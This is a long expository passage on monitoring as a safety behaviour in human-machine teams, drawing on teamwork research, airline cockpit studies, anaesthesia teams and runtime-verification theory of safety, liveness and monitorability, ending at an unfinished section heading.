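# Monitoring as a safety behaviour in human-machine teams, and why it cannot be complete

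## What monitoring in a team is, and where it can fail

In the study of teamwork, monitoring means watching a teammate or a shared process during the work, comparing what happens with what should happen, and noticing any difference. A co-pilot monitors when she follows the instruments while the captain flies, as does a nurse when he glances at the dose a colleague has drawn up. Monitoring helps safety because people are often badly placed to notice their own mistakes, and someone nearby may be better able to see them.

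Psychologists and computer scientists have studied monitoring in teams, mostly separately. Psychologists looked at human teams in settings such as cockpits, hospital wards and military units. In the 1990s, computer scientists building teams of cooperating robots and programs found that the teams lost coordination unless each member tracked what the others were doing. Both bodies of work are relevant to human-machine teams, in which people and automated agents work on interdependent tasks toward a common goal. The observer in such a team, whoever or whatever does the monitoring, can be a person, a simple program or an AI model.

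Members of human teams catch many errors by watching one another, but they miss some. Computer scientists have proved that some arrangements of observers cannot catch every error, however careful the observers are. The reason is easier to see with exact definitions of monitoring and perfect monitoring.

### Its place in teamwork

*Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005), a much-cited account of human teams, reviews twenty years of research and identifies five components of teamwork: team leadership, mutual performance monitoring, backup behaviour (helping or correcting a teammate who needs it), adaptability, and team orientation (the habit of taking other members' input seriously and putting the team's goals ahead of one's own). Shared mental models, closed-loop communication and mutual trust link and support these components. Much of the model consists of propositions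 for other researchers to test, so it is better read as a framework than as a set of findings.

In this model, mutual performance monitoring is keeping track of teammates' work while doing one's own, to check that things are running as expected and that people are following procedure. The word "mutual" distinguishes it from supervision, in which watching others is part of the job and comes with authority over them. A junior nurse who monitors a surgeon has no such authority and has other work to do. Salas and colleagues still give leaders the task of making it normal for team members to check one another.

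Performance appraisal judges a person over months to inform decisions about pay, training or promotion, whereas monitoring judges a piece of work while there is still time to correct it. The same observation can serve both purposes, so people who expect their slips to appear in an appraisal have a reason to hide them. Salas and colleagues warn that monitoring works only where the team accepts it as a way to do the job better, and that members may otherwise see it as keeping tabs on them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches the same behaviour to hospital staff as "cross-monitoring", and its *Tool: Cross-Monitoring* says that the practice is a safety net and does not mean spying.

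Salas and colleagues hold that monitoring needs trust, but also that team members who lack trust waste energy checking and inspecting each other. These claims are compatible if the trust is in teammates' intentions, as AHRQ describes it. A team member can trust a colleague's intentions completely and still check a medication dose.

Backup behaviour is how a team uses the information it gathers by monitoring. It can mean giving a teammate feedback, helping with the task, or taking the task over. In the Big Five model, monitoring improves results only through backup, so a team that monitors perfectly but never steps in gains nothing. Writers differ on where monitoring ends and backup begins. Salas and colleagues count feedback as both a sign of monitoring and a form of backup. A questionnaire for hospital staff in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists correcting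 each other's mistakes under monitoring, but cautioning each other about danger under mutual support. It seems most useful to define monitoring as ending when the observer registers a difference, because everything after that can go wrong separately.

### Four steps, and a loose screw

Preventing an accident through monitoring takes four steps. Somebody has to observe the work, compare it with an expectation, and tell whoever needs to know, and then somebody has to act. Salas and colleagues mention an assembly-line worker who fails to tighten a screw fully. Suppose the next worker on the line is well placed to notice the loose screw.

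She may not observe it. Her eyes are on her own part of the job and the unit goes past.

She may see the screw but not realise that anything is wrong. Its head stands slightly above the surface, and she has never learned that it should sit flush. Shared mental models are meant to prevent this failure. They are the common understanding that team members have of the task, the equipment and who does what, and they give each member an idea of what the others should be doing. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Best practice in pilot monitoring* recommends a practical version of this for pilots, "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot or the other pilot has control. A pilot who does this always has an expectation of what should happen, so a departure from it stands out.

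She may notice that the screw is loose but fail to get the message across. She may be reluctant to correct the man upstream because he is more experienced, or she may shout over the machinery and he may nod, thinking she said something else. Closed-loop communication addresses such misunderstandings. The sender gives the message, the receiver interprets and acknowledges it, and the sender checks that it was understood as intended. For reluctance to speak, the hospital questionnaire sets a demanding standard: staff worried about a patient's safety should keep challenging others until they are sure someone has heard the concern.

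Finally, he may understand her but not act in time. He means to go back to it, but the unit is boxed before he does.

The customer gets the same loose screw in all four cases, but the remedies have little in common. Brighter lighting won't help a worker who doesn't know what a tight screw looks like, and a course on speaking up won't help one who never saw the problem. A worker who notices the loose screw could also tighten it herself without telling the man upstream, which fixes that unit but leaves him to go on making the same mistake.

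Much of monitoring is hard to study from outside because its early steps leave no visible trace. Salas and colleagues point out that when nobody makes an error, there is no accepted way to tell whether anyone is monitoring. For example, a worker who checked every screw and found them tight looks the same to an observer as one who was daydreaming.

### Being told, and going to look

Monitoring can be passive or active. In passive monitoring, someone or something notifies the observer when the situation changes. In active monitoring, the observer looks for information and uses what it can see to infer what it cannot. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) credits the distinction to *The Evolution of Sharedplans* (Grosz and Kraus, 1999). SharedPlans is a theory of what several agents must intend and believe to carry out a plan together.

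Being told generally takes less effort than watching. The observer does nothing until a message comes in, and then doesn't have to guess what an onlooker would. But it works only if the sender knows that something has changed and chooses to report it, and the report arrives. Kaminka and Tambe worked with programs that simulate helicopter pilots in a virtual battlefield, and describe a mission that went wrong because a message did not arrive. A scout flew ahead to find the enemy while two attackers waited for its radio message. Only one attacker received it. The other stayed where it was indefinitely while its teammates carried on without it. None of the three programs detected a problem, because each treated the absence of any message to the contrary as a sign that the others were acting in coordination with it. The basic weakness of passive monitoring, which relies on being told, is that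 the observer cannot tell from silence whether a teammate is fine or has a broken radio.

Observing a teammate directly works even when the radio is broken, but it takes attention from a person or computation from a program. It also involves guesswork. In the same simulation, an attacker sitting on the ground might be waiting for the scout's signal or obeying an order from headquarters to halt, and its visible behaviour would be the same in either case. Kaminka and Tambe assume that limits on bandwidth and computing power stop any agent from monitoring all the others fully all the time, and they call the question of how much monitoring is enough the Monitoring Selectivity Problem.

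People who design workplaces for humans face the same trade-off. Salas and colleagues recall a proposal from the 1950s to put control panels within sight of everyone who needed them, so that nobody had to wait for a teammate to pass on a reading. They object that there is often too much information for every member to have all of it in view. Most teams mix the two methods and have to decide which facts a teammate may report and which somebody must go and check.

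### Misses, false alarms and perfect monitoring

Whatever the method, monitoring has four possible outcomes, because an observer either raises an alarm or stays quiet, and there either is a failure or there isn't. For example, suppose an inspector checks 1,000 screws, of which 10 are loose.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Screw is loose | Correct alarm (true positive): 8 | Miss (false negative): 2 |
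| Screw is tight | False alarm (false positive): 4 | Correct silence (true negative): 986 |

A miss is a failure that no alarm reports, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has failed. The inspector in the table is right about 994 screws out of 1,000, but an inspector who passed every screw without checking would be right about 990. When failures are rare, an overall score is almost uninformative, so one has to count misses and false alarms separately.

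Monitoring is sound if it never gives a false alarm, and complete if it never misses a failure of the kind it watches for. Let F be the set of cases in which something has failed and A the set of cases in which an alarm goes off. Soundness means that A is a subset of F, and completeness means that F is a subset of A.

Soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone. A smoke detector with no battery is sound because it never gives a false alarm, and a siren that never stops is complete because it never misses a problem, but neither is useful. Perfect monitoring must therefore be both sound and complete, so that A and F are the same set and an alarm sounds when, and only when, something is wrong. False alarms also reduce the time available for monitoring, because someone has to investigate each one.

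The word "never" is deliberately strong, because completeness is a guarantee about every case that could arise, including those that haven't yet. An inspector who has missed nothing all year has a good record, but no such guarantee.

The phrase "of the kind it watches for" is also important, because a monitor can miss other kinds of error. Kaminka and Tambe use the example of cars driving in convoy. An observer might check flawlessly that all the cars have the same heading. But if the whole convoy is driving towards the wrong town, the observer will find no error, because the cars' headings match. Finding the error would require a different check, against the map.

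Even complete monitoring does not make a team safe, because the team also has to act on the alarms. Of the four ways to let the loose screw through, the first three are misses, since no alarm reached anybody. In the fourth, the team received and understood the alarm but left the screw loose.

### More than one viewpoint

A viewpoint is the part of the team's behaviour and surroundings that one observer can see. Drivers in the convoy have different viewpoints, and each can learn from how the others drive. If the cars ahead suddenly swing left, a driver further back can infer that there is an obstacle or a turning she cannot see.

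Adding viewpoints ought to reduce misses, because if a team treats an alarm from any member as an alarm, a failure gets through only when every member misses it. AHRQ's examples follow this logic. Remote staff watch over the staff of an intensive care unit, and patients who read their own test results through an online portal can spot something the clinic overlooked. How much a second observer adds depends on how much their view differs from the first. Two people with the same training who stand in the same place may well overlook the same things. Similarly, Salas and colleagues think a team's shared mental models should be compatible rather than identical, because members who understand everything in the same way have fewer alternatives to offer.

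If any member's alarm counts, the team also collects every member's false alarms. A team could require two members to agree before it takes an alarm seriously, but this would bring back some of the misses as it cut the false alarms. Extra viewpoints avoid this trade-off only when each observer is already sound, or when the new view resolves what the old one left ambiguous. A single observer often cannot resolve that ambiguity, however well it reasons about what it sees.

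### When some of the teammates are machines

Pilots have long had machines as teammates, and the CAA's *Make monitoring matter* defines monitoring to cover the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the automation's modes as well as the other pilot's actions. Machines can also monitor people. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes work on machines that estimate an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural signals to detect when the person is in difficulty. *Socratic* (Seo, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI system that watches a human team at work, looks for mismatches in how members understand their shared task, and gives advice. It tries to correct the members' expectations before they cause mistakes.

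The four steps stay the same when a machine joins the team, but each of them gets harder in its own way.

Speed mostly affects the last two steps. A program can complete hundreds of operations in the time a person takes to read about one of them. Either the program waits for approval and loses much of the speed that made it useful, or the person reviews the work afterwards, when some of the harm may be irreversible.

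Team size affects the first step. If everyone watches everyone else, a team of three has 6 pairings of observer and observed, and a team of 100 has 9,900. Programs are easy to copy, so a human-machine team can grow to that size without anyone having planned for the monitoring.

Opaque reasoning makes active monitoring difficult, because the monitor needs some idea of what a teammate would do under each plan it might be following to compare with what the teammate actually does. Kaminka and Tambe's programs could interpret one another because the designers had written out a library of every plan that a pilot might execute. People do something similar with other people by drawing on their own experience of the job. Neither a plan library nor experience of the job helps much with a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a list of plans that an observer could consult.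 Asking the network to explain itself is passive monitoring, because it relies on a report from the teammate under observation. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) addresses the problem that a monitor often cannot rely on deployed agents to communicate their state. Even when a system explains itself fluently, the explanation may not match whatever produced the behaviour.

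Monitoring can also fail because programs make different errors from people. A tired colleague slows down and hesitates, so an experienced teammate knows to check his work more closely, but a program gives no such warning. Its wrong answers can sound just like its right ones. It can fail on a case that any person would find easy, and if a thousand copies are running, they may all fail on that case together. An observer who has learned to recognise human error will be looking for the wrong signs. The difference could also be an advantage, since a person and a program that make different mistakes have some chance of catching each other's, provided that somebody has arranged for each to see the other's work.

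## How much human teams catch by watching one another

Some of the most detailed counts of the errors that monitoring stops come from airline cockpits, where monitoring is a formal job. On each flight, one pilot flies while the other, the monitoring pilot, watches the instruments and the flying pilot's actions, makes certain announcements and reads out checklists. The captain and the first officer, who is second in command, commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next.

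### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study, investigated why these defences sometimes fail. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the jumpseat, a spare cockpit seat. He studied each airline's manual beforehand and recorded every departure from it that he could see, however minor, and whether anyone noticed and corrected it. The researchers call these departures "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible. For example, a pilot who delays a routine announcement by a few seconds to listen to air traffic control has deviated from the manual but has prioritised correctly.

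Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 314 were in primary procedures (operating the aircraft, navigating, planning and communicating) and 194 were in the use of checklists. The largest group, 391, were lapses in monitoring, such as a missing announcement or a skipped cross-check. Each flight offers a huge number of opportunities to deviate, with 197 items to read out or answer in one airline's checklists alone. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under one percent of their opportunities.

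Somebody caught and corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. The pilot who had deviated made 17% of these catches, and the other pilot made 63%. Most of the rest came from air traffic controllers and from Berman, who had a duty to speak up about serious safety concerns and made 11 catches. The other pilot therefore caught about 101 of the 899 deviations, or 11%.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of deviation:

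| Deviation | Times seen | Times caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft system wrongly set | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Misuse of the flight management computer | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Required announcement late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Poor planning for, or response to, contingencies | 57 | 3 | 5% |
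| Required cross-check skipped | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Overall, crews and others caught 35% of deviations in primary procedures, 14% of those in checklists and 6% of those in monitoring. Monitoring therefore helped correct a fair share of mistakes in operating the aircraft, but people rarely noticed lapses in the monitoring itself.

Rank also mattered. As monitoring pilots, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations and first officers caught 12.1%. The counts cannot show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were reluctant to correct a superior.

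The most worrying cases were on the approach to landing. An approach is "unstabilised" if the aircraft's speed, height, engine thrust or configuration is outside set limits. If it is still unstabilised at a final checkpoint, 500 or 1,000 feet up depending on the airline, the crew should abandon the landing and go around. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstabilised at some stage. Two crews fixed the problem before the final checkpoint and one went around, but the other eight landed. All eight got the aircraft under control before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed too far down the runway. Monitoring pilots left out required warnings during these approaches, even though a flying pilot struggling to slow the aircraft may be the last to realise how far outside the limits it is.

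### Why so much went uncorrected

Dismukes and Berman did not interview the crews, so their explanations are informed conjecture. They suggest that pilots catch what is conspicuous or looks dangerous. A wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel can send the aircraft to the wrong altitude, where either pilot or a controller may notice it. A skipped cross-check usually has no visible effect, because the item was set correctly anyway. Pilots therefore get no feedback when their checking becomes careless, and may not notice that it has.

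Even a pilot who does check may see what he expects to see, which Dismukes and Berman call "looking without seeing". After seeing a switch in the right position on many flights, a pilot can glance at it in the wrong position and perceive it as right. Reliable equipment encourages similar lapses. Monitoring pilots should announce when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, but they missed this call or made it late about a third of the time, perhaps because a dependable chime sounds at the same point. The chime may not sound if someone has set the automation wrongly.

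Pilots saw other deviations but let them pass. In simulator research by Orasanu, McDonnell and Davison (1999), cited by Dismukes and Berman, pilots' most common reason for not challenging an error was that they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common was that they had not noticed it. Training pilots to scan the instruments better would not help with the errors they see and let pass.

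Letting small slips go is often reasonable. A first officer who pointed out every slip would make the cockpit tense, and a captain who did so might discourage the first officer from speaking at all. But pilots cannot always tell at the time which slips are harmless. In 2005 a Helios Airways crew took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressurisation switched to manual. They had missed the setting in their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. When a warning sounded, they apparently mistook it for a different one. They kept climbing until they passed out, and all 121 people on board died.

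### When crews stop monitoring

Pilots' own reports suggest when monitoring is most likely to fail. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, analysed 200 reports of monitoring errors sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) between 1992 and 1996. They left out problems with monitoring radio and cockpit conversations.

In 76% of the reports, the error began while the aircraft was climbing, descending, on approach or preparing to leave its cruising altitude. The jumpseat data show a similar pattern. Of the 391 monitoring deviations, 268 (69%) occurred in the climb or descent and only 24 in cruise, although cruise typically lasts longer. Some of this similarity is to be expected, because the "1,000 feet to go" call accounts for 137 of the jumpseat deviations and is made only when an aircraft is changing altitude.

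High workload was common too. In 60% of the reports the crew had been doing two or more other flight-related tasks around the time of the error, and in 28% they had been doing one. The most common distraction was programming the flight management computer, which came up in 52 reports. One pilot described coming within seconds of a stall because he was reviewing a chart during the climb and relying on the autopilot. He thought his colleague, who was making a passenger announcement, might otherwise have noticed the falling speed sooner.

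Sumwalt and colleagues were surprised that in 40% of the reports the crew had been doing at most one other task. Similarly, Dismukes and Berman found no more deviations on flights that were running late than on other flights. Rescheduling paperwork and announcements should help, but crews with little else to do also stop monitoring.

The flight crew noticed the error in 100 of the 187 reports that recorded how it was found, air traffic control in 84 and an onboard alarm in 23, with some overlap. In the reports that included a figure, the aircraft had strayed an average of 1,100 feet from its assigned altitude or flown an average of 11 miles before anybody noticed. Controllers in much of US airspace nominally kept aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 miles apart laterally, so an error of this size could use up the whole safety margin.

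These percentages come from the first 200 suitable accounts that people chose to send in, so they are not failure rates. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from them about monitoring errors in general.

### Whether more monitoring makes a better team

The cockpit studies give an idea of how much monitoring catches, but not of how much better a team would do if it monitored more. Marks and Panzer (2004) addressed this in *The Influence of Team Monitoring on Team Processes and Performance*, a study of 32 three-person teams in a simulated flight-combat exercise. Teams that monitored more also coordinated better and gave better feedback, which in turn went with better performance. This may be because a pilot who watches a teammate knows when to start her own manoeuvre and can tell him if he is drifting off course.

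Measurements like these leave some doubt about cause and effect, because good teams may do more of everything. Experiments that change how much a team can monitor are more convincing. Rasker, Post and Schraagen ran such experiments with command-and-control teams in *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback on developing a shared mental model*, and found that teams performed better when they could monitor. However, their definition of performance monitoring includes giving feedback during the task, so the experiments test watching and talking together and don't show how much the watching contributes.

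The benefit also seems to depend on how the work is divided. *When does teamwork translate into improved team performance?* (2010) describes an experiment with 276 business students in 69 teams, about half of which had a problem with how their workload was distributed. Monitoring improved performance in the teams with that problem. *Harmful Help* (2008) reports that people who back up their teammates neglect their own tasks, especially when the workload is evenly spread. So monitoring seems most useful when one member has too much to do and another has time to spare.

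Bjomberg (2014), in *Mutual Performance Monitoring in Virtual Teams*, put 161 people into 47 teams that made decisions together over chat and email. Monitoring was associated with greater confidence in the team, less slacking and more satisfaction with teammates, but not with better performance. This could be because chat and email give teammates little to monitor.

It could also be a matter of sample size. If the true correlation between monitoring and performance were 0.3, a useful effect, a study of 47 teams that tested for a simple correlation would fail to reach statistical significance nearly half the time, and a study of 32 teams would fail about six times in ten. A null result from a study this small is therefore weak evidence that monitoring does nothing. Small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large estimate can reach significance. These experiments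 make it plausible that monitoring helps, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much.

### What good anaesthesia teams did differently

Kolbe, Grote and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring and Talking to the Room*, observed 27 hospital anaesthesia teams during their normal work of putting patients under general anaesthetic. The researchers coded what team members said and did, and scored each team's performance with a checklist validated by a panel of experts.

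Members of the better and worse teams monitored one another equally often. The teams differed in what members did next, which the researchers studied with lag sequential analysis. This method tests whether one behaviour follows another more often than chance would predict. If speaking up makes up 5% of a team's actions, but 15% of its actions straight after one member has checked on another, then monitoring tends to lead to speaking up in that team.

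In the better teams, members followed monitoring by speaking up, helping or giving instructions. Better and worse teams did equally often what is called "talking to the room", which means saying something aloud without addressing anyone in particular. In the better teams, this tended to prompt more talking to the room and did not tend to prompt instructions.

A hospital that audited how often its staff check on one another would therefore have rated the good and bad teams similarly. This seems to conflict with Marks and Panzer, who found that the amount of monitoring mattered. Perhaps trained anaesthesia staff all monitor enough to notice most problems, so they differ in how they respond, whereas the combat teams varied more in whether they looked at all. In both studies, monitoring helped through what people did with the information, as Salas and colleagues' model of teamwork predicts.

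Like the combat exercise, the anaesthesia study does not establish cause and effect. Skilled anaesthetists may speak up more because they are better at recognising trouble, and would perform well anyway. If so, training a weaker team to speak up after each check would help less than the comparison suggests.

### Errors caught and patients harmed

Kolbe and colleagues scored teams on how well they carried out the procedure, not on whether patients came to harm. This matters because most errors harm nobody, whether or not someone catches them. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of their flights. Of these, 460 (89%) had no discernible effect beyond slightly weakening the safeguards. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44 put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system wrongly set. None of the deviations caused an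 accident, but accidents are too rare for 60 flights to show whether monitoring prevents them.

The same problem arises with remote intensive-care staff, who watch patients' data from another site and alert the ward when they see something wrong. To work out how many injuries their alerts prevent, one needs to know how many of the problems would have injured a patient if nobody had acted, and how many of those the ward would have missed. Suppose the remote staff raise 1,000 correct alerts a year. If one problem in ten would have caused an injury, and the bedside nurses would have caught nine in ten of those in time, the remote staff have prevented 10 injuries, though the hospital could also truthfully report 1,000 correct alerts.

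Nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert, so the only way to estimate it is to compare patients. Comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces remote staff can mislead, because staffing, treatments and the mix of patients may change over the same period. Randomly assigning intensive-care units to have remote staff or not would deal with this problem. But if the remote staff were specialists who also advised on treatment, the trial would test their advice as well as their monitoring. That result may suffice for someone deciding whether to buy the service, but it would not show whether monitoring alone is enough.

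### Why field evidence is hard to read

Accident investigations can make monitoring look much less effective than it is, because they leave out the errors that a colleague caught in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) reviewed 37 major airline accidents that it attributed to crew error, and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of them. Suppose crews make 1,000 errors that would each cause a crash if nobody caught them, and monitoring catches 990. Investigators would find that monitoring failed in all ten crashes, even though it caught 99% of the errors.

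Successful catches are hard to count because they leave little record. On one of the flights that Berman observed, a ground controller gave another aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two planes nose to nose. The first officer heard it, saw the conflict at once and challenged the controller. If Berman hadn't been in the jumpseat, there might have been no record of it. A pilot who notices a switch in the wrong position and quietly corrects it leaves even less evidence, and an observer in the cockpit can miss that too. Berman was sometimes taking notes just when the crew was busiest.

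The share caught also depends on what the observer counts as an error. Dismukes and Berman compare their 18% with 36% in an audit of ordinary flights by Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich (1999) and 63% in a simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli (2006). They think their figure is lower partly because they deliberately recorded trivial deviations, which crews have little reason to correct. A team could raise its score just by not recording minor slips. An organisation comparing two teams, or the same team before and after a change, has to use the same definition of an error throughout.

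Finally, teams that monitor well tend to be good at other teamwork skills too. *A meta-analysis of teamwork processes* supports a model in which these skills all reflect one general factor. Trust may be part of the reason. UC San Diego's *Team Monitoring/Backup Behavior* summarises a study by De Jong and Elfring (2010), in which trust improved the performance of established teams partly through more monitoring and partly through more effort. Someone who compared only monitoring and performance in such teams would wrongly credit monitoring with some of the benefit of the extra effort.

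Crews on their first flight together averaged 10.1 deviations in primary procedures, compared with 4.7 for other crews. Pilots who have flown together before may find it easier to challenge each other, but they also make fewer errors in the first place, so a good safety record does not show how much their monitoring contributed.

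## Deciding what to watch for

Berman could count the pilots' deviations because each airline had a written manual. A new human-machine team has no such manual, so its designer has to turn a wish, such as "be safe", into statements specific enough for an observer to check. Some wishes are hard to make that specific. Others can be stated precisely, but no amount of watching can establish whether the team has met them.

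A hospital pharmacy can serve as an example. A robot arm fetches medicines from shelves inside a fenced zone, which technicians enter to restock. A software agent takes requests from the wards and sends orders to the arm, and a pharmacist checks what goes out.

### Goals, relations and norms

An observer in the pharmacy could base its expectations on the goals of the task. Each ward should receive the medicines it needs, so the observer compares deliveries with needs. This can reveal a failure whatever its cause, including a wrong plan that everyone followed faithfully. But somebody has to know what the ward needs, and the evidence tends to come late, when a patient may already have taken the wrong medicine.

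An observer can also watch for violations of the relations that should hold between teammates. For example, the arm and a technician should never be in the zone together, and the agent and the pharmacist should be working from the same version of an order. An observer can check that two versions match without knowing which is right, often before anything leaves the building. Such checks reveal breakdowns in coordination but miss mistakes that the whole team shares, such as the convoy driving towards the wrong town.

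Norms are the remaining source of things to watch for. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) treat a norm as an expected behaviour in a social setting, and norm monitoring as determining whether an individual follows it. The pharmacy might have a norm that a second person checks every controlled drug. Watching for breaches reveals weakened safeguards before anyone is harmed, much as Berman recorded skipped cross-checks that had no visible effect. It also produces alarms about sensible exceptions and misses any harm that no rule covers.

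Norms differ in who can monitor them. Dastani and colleagues distinguish legal norms, which officials monitor, from social norms, which peers monitor, and moral norms, which individuals monitor in themselves. They also include rational norms, such as the axioms of logic. Social norms are usually unwritten. Technicians may all know not to interrupt a colleague who is counting tablets, but a program can't check this until someone decides what counts as an interruption.

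Norms about how an agent reasons are harder still to monitor. Dastani and colleagues argue that monitoring them makes no sense without some access to the agent's internal state. Suppose the software agent must consider a patient's allergies before it approves a substitute medicine. An outside observer can check whether the agent opened the allergy record, but not whether the record influenced its decision.

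### From a rule to visible events

Sensors report pixels, weights and door openings rather than breaches of norms, so somebody has to specify which combinations amount to a breach. Dastani and colleagues give the example of public surveillance, where software first labels short activities in the video, such as walking or standing still, and then combines them into longer ones, such as leaving an object unattended. In the pharmacy, "a person is in the zone" might be defined as "the floor sensor reads more than 20 kilograms".

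The translation can go wrong even when the events are simple. Ferrando and Malvone, in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, simulate a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One requirement is that when the rover finds a cut in a barrel, it issues a warning. They write this in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, where ♦ means "at some time", □ means "always" and ○ means "at the next step". With c for a cut and w for a warning, their formula is

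♦(c ∧ ○w)

This is true if at some time there is a cut and a warning comes at the next step. A rover that warned about one cut and ignored the next nine would satisfy it. A monitor for this formula could never report a violation either, because a cut followed by a warning might always come later. A designer who wants a warning for every cut needs a different formula:

□(c → ○w)

Both could pass for the English sentence, so it is worth testing a formula on a few runs that ought to fail.

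The observer must also be able to see the events in the formula. Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial if there are two different runs it cannot tell apart. Suppose the floor sensor gives the same reading for a technician as for a loaded trolley. When the arm enters the zone, the monitor must respond to both in the same way, so it will either raise a false alarm for the trolley or miss the technician. Better analysis of the same readings cannot make this monitor both sound and complete.

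The designer can buy a better sensor or change the rule. A stricter rule that keeps the arm out whenever anything heavy is in the zone protects the technician, but it also stops the arm for trolleys. Dastani and colleagues describe the opposite approach, weakening the requirement until the monitor can detect every breach of it. If the only available sensor detects staff badges, for example, the rule could cover only people who wear one. Monitoring would then be complete for the new rule, but a visitor without a badge would be unprotected. Anyone who reads that a monitor catches every violation should therefore check what the rule required before the designer adapted it to the monitor.

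### Safety and liveness

Even an observer who sees every event cannot check some requirements, because it only ever sees a finite stretch of behaviour. Many systems have no planned end, so theorists treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, s₀s₁s₂…, and repeat the last state forever if the system stops. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) exactly defines two kinds of property.

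A safety property prohibits something bad. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended into a run that satisfies P. An example is "The arm never enters the zone while a person is there." If the arm enters while someone is there, the violation occurs at a specific moment, and good behaviour afterwards cannot undo it.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider define P as a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P. "The agent eventually answers every request" is an example, because however long a ward has waited, the answer may still come.

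"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Failing to send an urgent medicine could kill a patient, but "the medicine eventually arrives" is a liveness property, not a safety property. The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system can satisfy every safety property by doing nothing. The pharmacy's designer therefore can't simply drop the liveness properties, because a switched-off arm would then pass every check.

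Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property if every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning can be continued into P, that continuation is in L. If it cannot, all of its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

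For example, the pharmacy might require that the arm stays parked until the pharmacist signs the order (the safety part) and that she eventually signs it (the liveness part). An observer can catch every breach of the safety part, but can never establish that she has failed to sign, because she could still do so later.

How the designer splits a requirement matters, because Alpern and Schneider also proved that, for a system with at least two states, any property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, a designer could replace the rule that the arm never enters an occupied zone with two others. The first is that either the arm never does this or a status lamp eventually stays green forever. The second is the same, except that the lamp stays red. The lamp cannot do both, so together the two rules are equivalent to the original. But after the arm has entered, either rule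 could still be satisfied on its own, so two observers who each checked one rule would never raise an alarm. The example is contrived, but it shows that observers can check every part of a requirement and still miss a violation of the whole.

### What a finite observation can settle

An observer may also want to confirm that a team has met a requirement. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* therefore gives a monitor three verdicts. The verdict is true if every continuation of the behaviour observed so far satisfies the requirement, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise.

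One of their examples is a program that must not start any parallel tasks before it has finished initialising. In the pharmacy, the equivalent rule is that the arm must not move until it has finished calibrating. The verdict is false if the arm moves first and true if calibration finishes first, in which case someone can switch the monitor off. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

An inconclusive verdict is tolerable if further watching might resolve it. Bauer and colleagues call a finite observation an ugly prefix if no finite extension of it would produce a verdict of true or false. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. This definition builds on one by Pnueli and Zaks, who asked whether a property is still monitorable after a particular observation.

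*Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) explains why a requirement of the form "the agent eventually answers every request" is not monitorable. Any finite record could continue with every request answered or with one request waiting forever, so a monitor can never reach a verdict.

| Requirement | Can an observer establish a violation? | Can an observer confirm success? | Monitorable? |
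|---|---|---|---|
| The arm never enters the zone while a person is there | Yes, always | No | Yes |
| The arm eventually returns to its dock | No | Yes | Yes |
| The arm finishes calibrating, and does not move before then | Only if the arm moves first | Yes | Yes |
| The agent eventually answers every request | No | No | No |
| The agent answers every request within 30 minutes | Yes, always | No | Yes |

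A monitorable property can still have violations that the monitor misses, as the second row shows. The requirement about the dock is monitorable because an observer can confirm it when the arm returns. If the arm never returns, the monitor waits forever and raises no alarm. Monitoring can be both sound and complete only for safety properties.

Unmonitorable requirements are common. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on 97 usable formulas from a survey of software specifications and found that 43 (44 in a later passage) could only ever produce an inconclusive verdict. Engineers wrote these specifications for system design, where mathematical proof can deal with infinite runs, so the share may be lower among requirements written for an observer. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an observer can check everything in a design specification.

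There is also no simple rule for identifying unmonitorable formulas by their form. Bauer proved that deciding whether a formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The formulas in the survey were much easier to handle, and a program by Bauer and colleagues produced compact monitors for the monitorable ones.

### Adding a deadline

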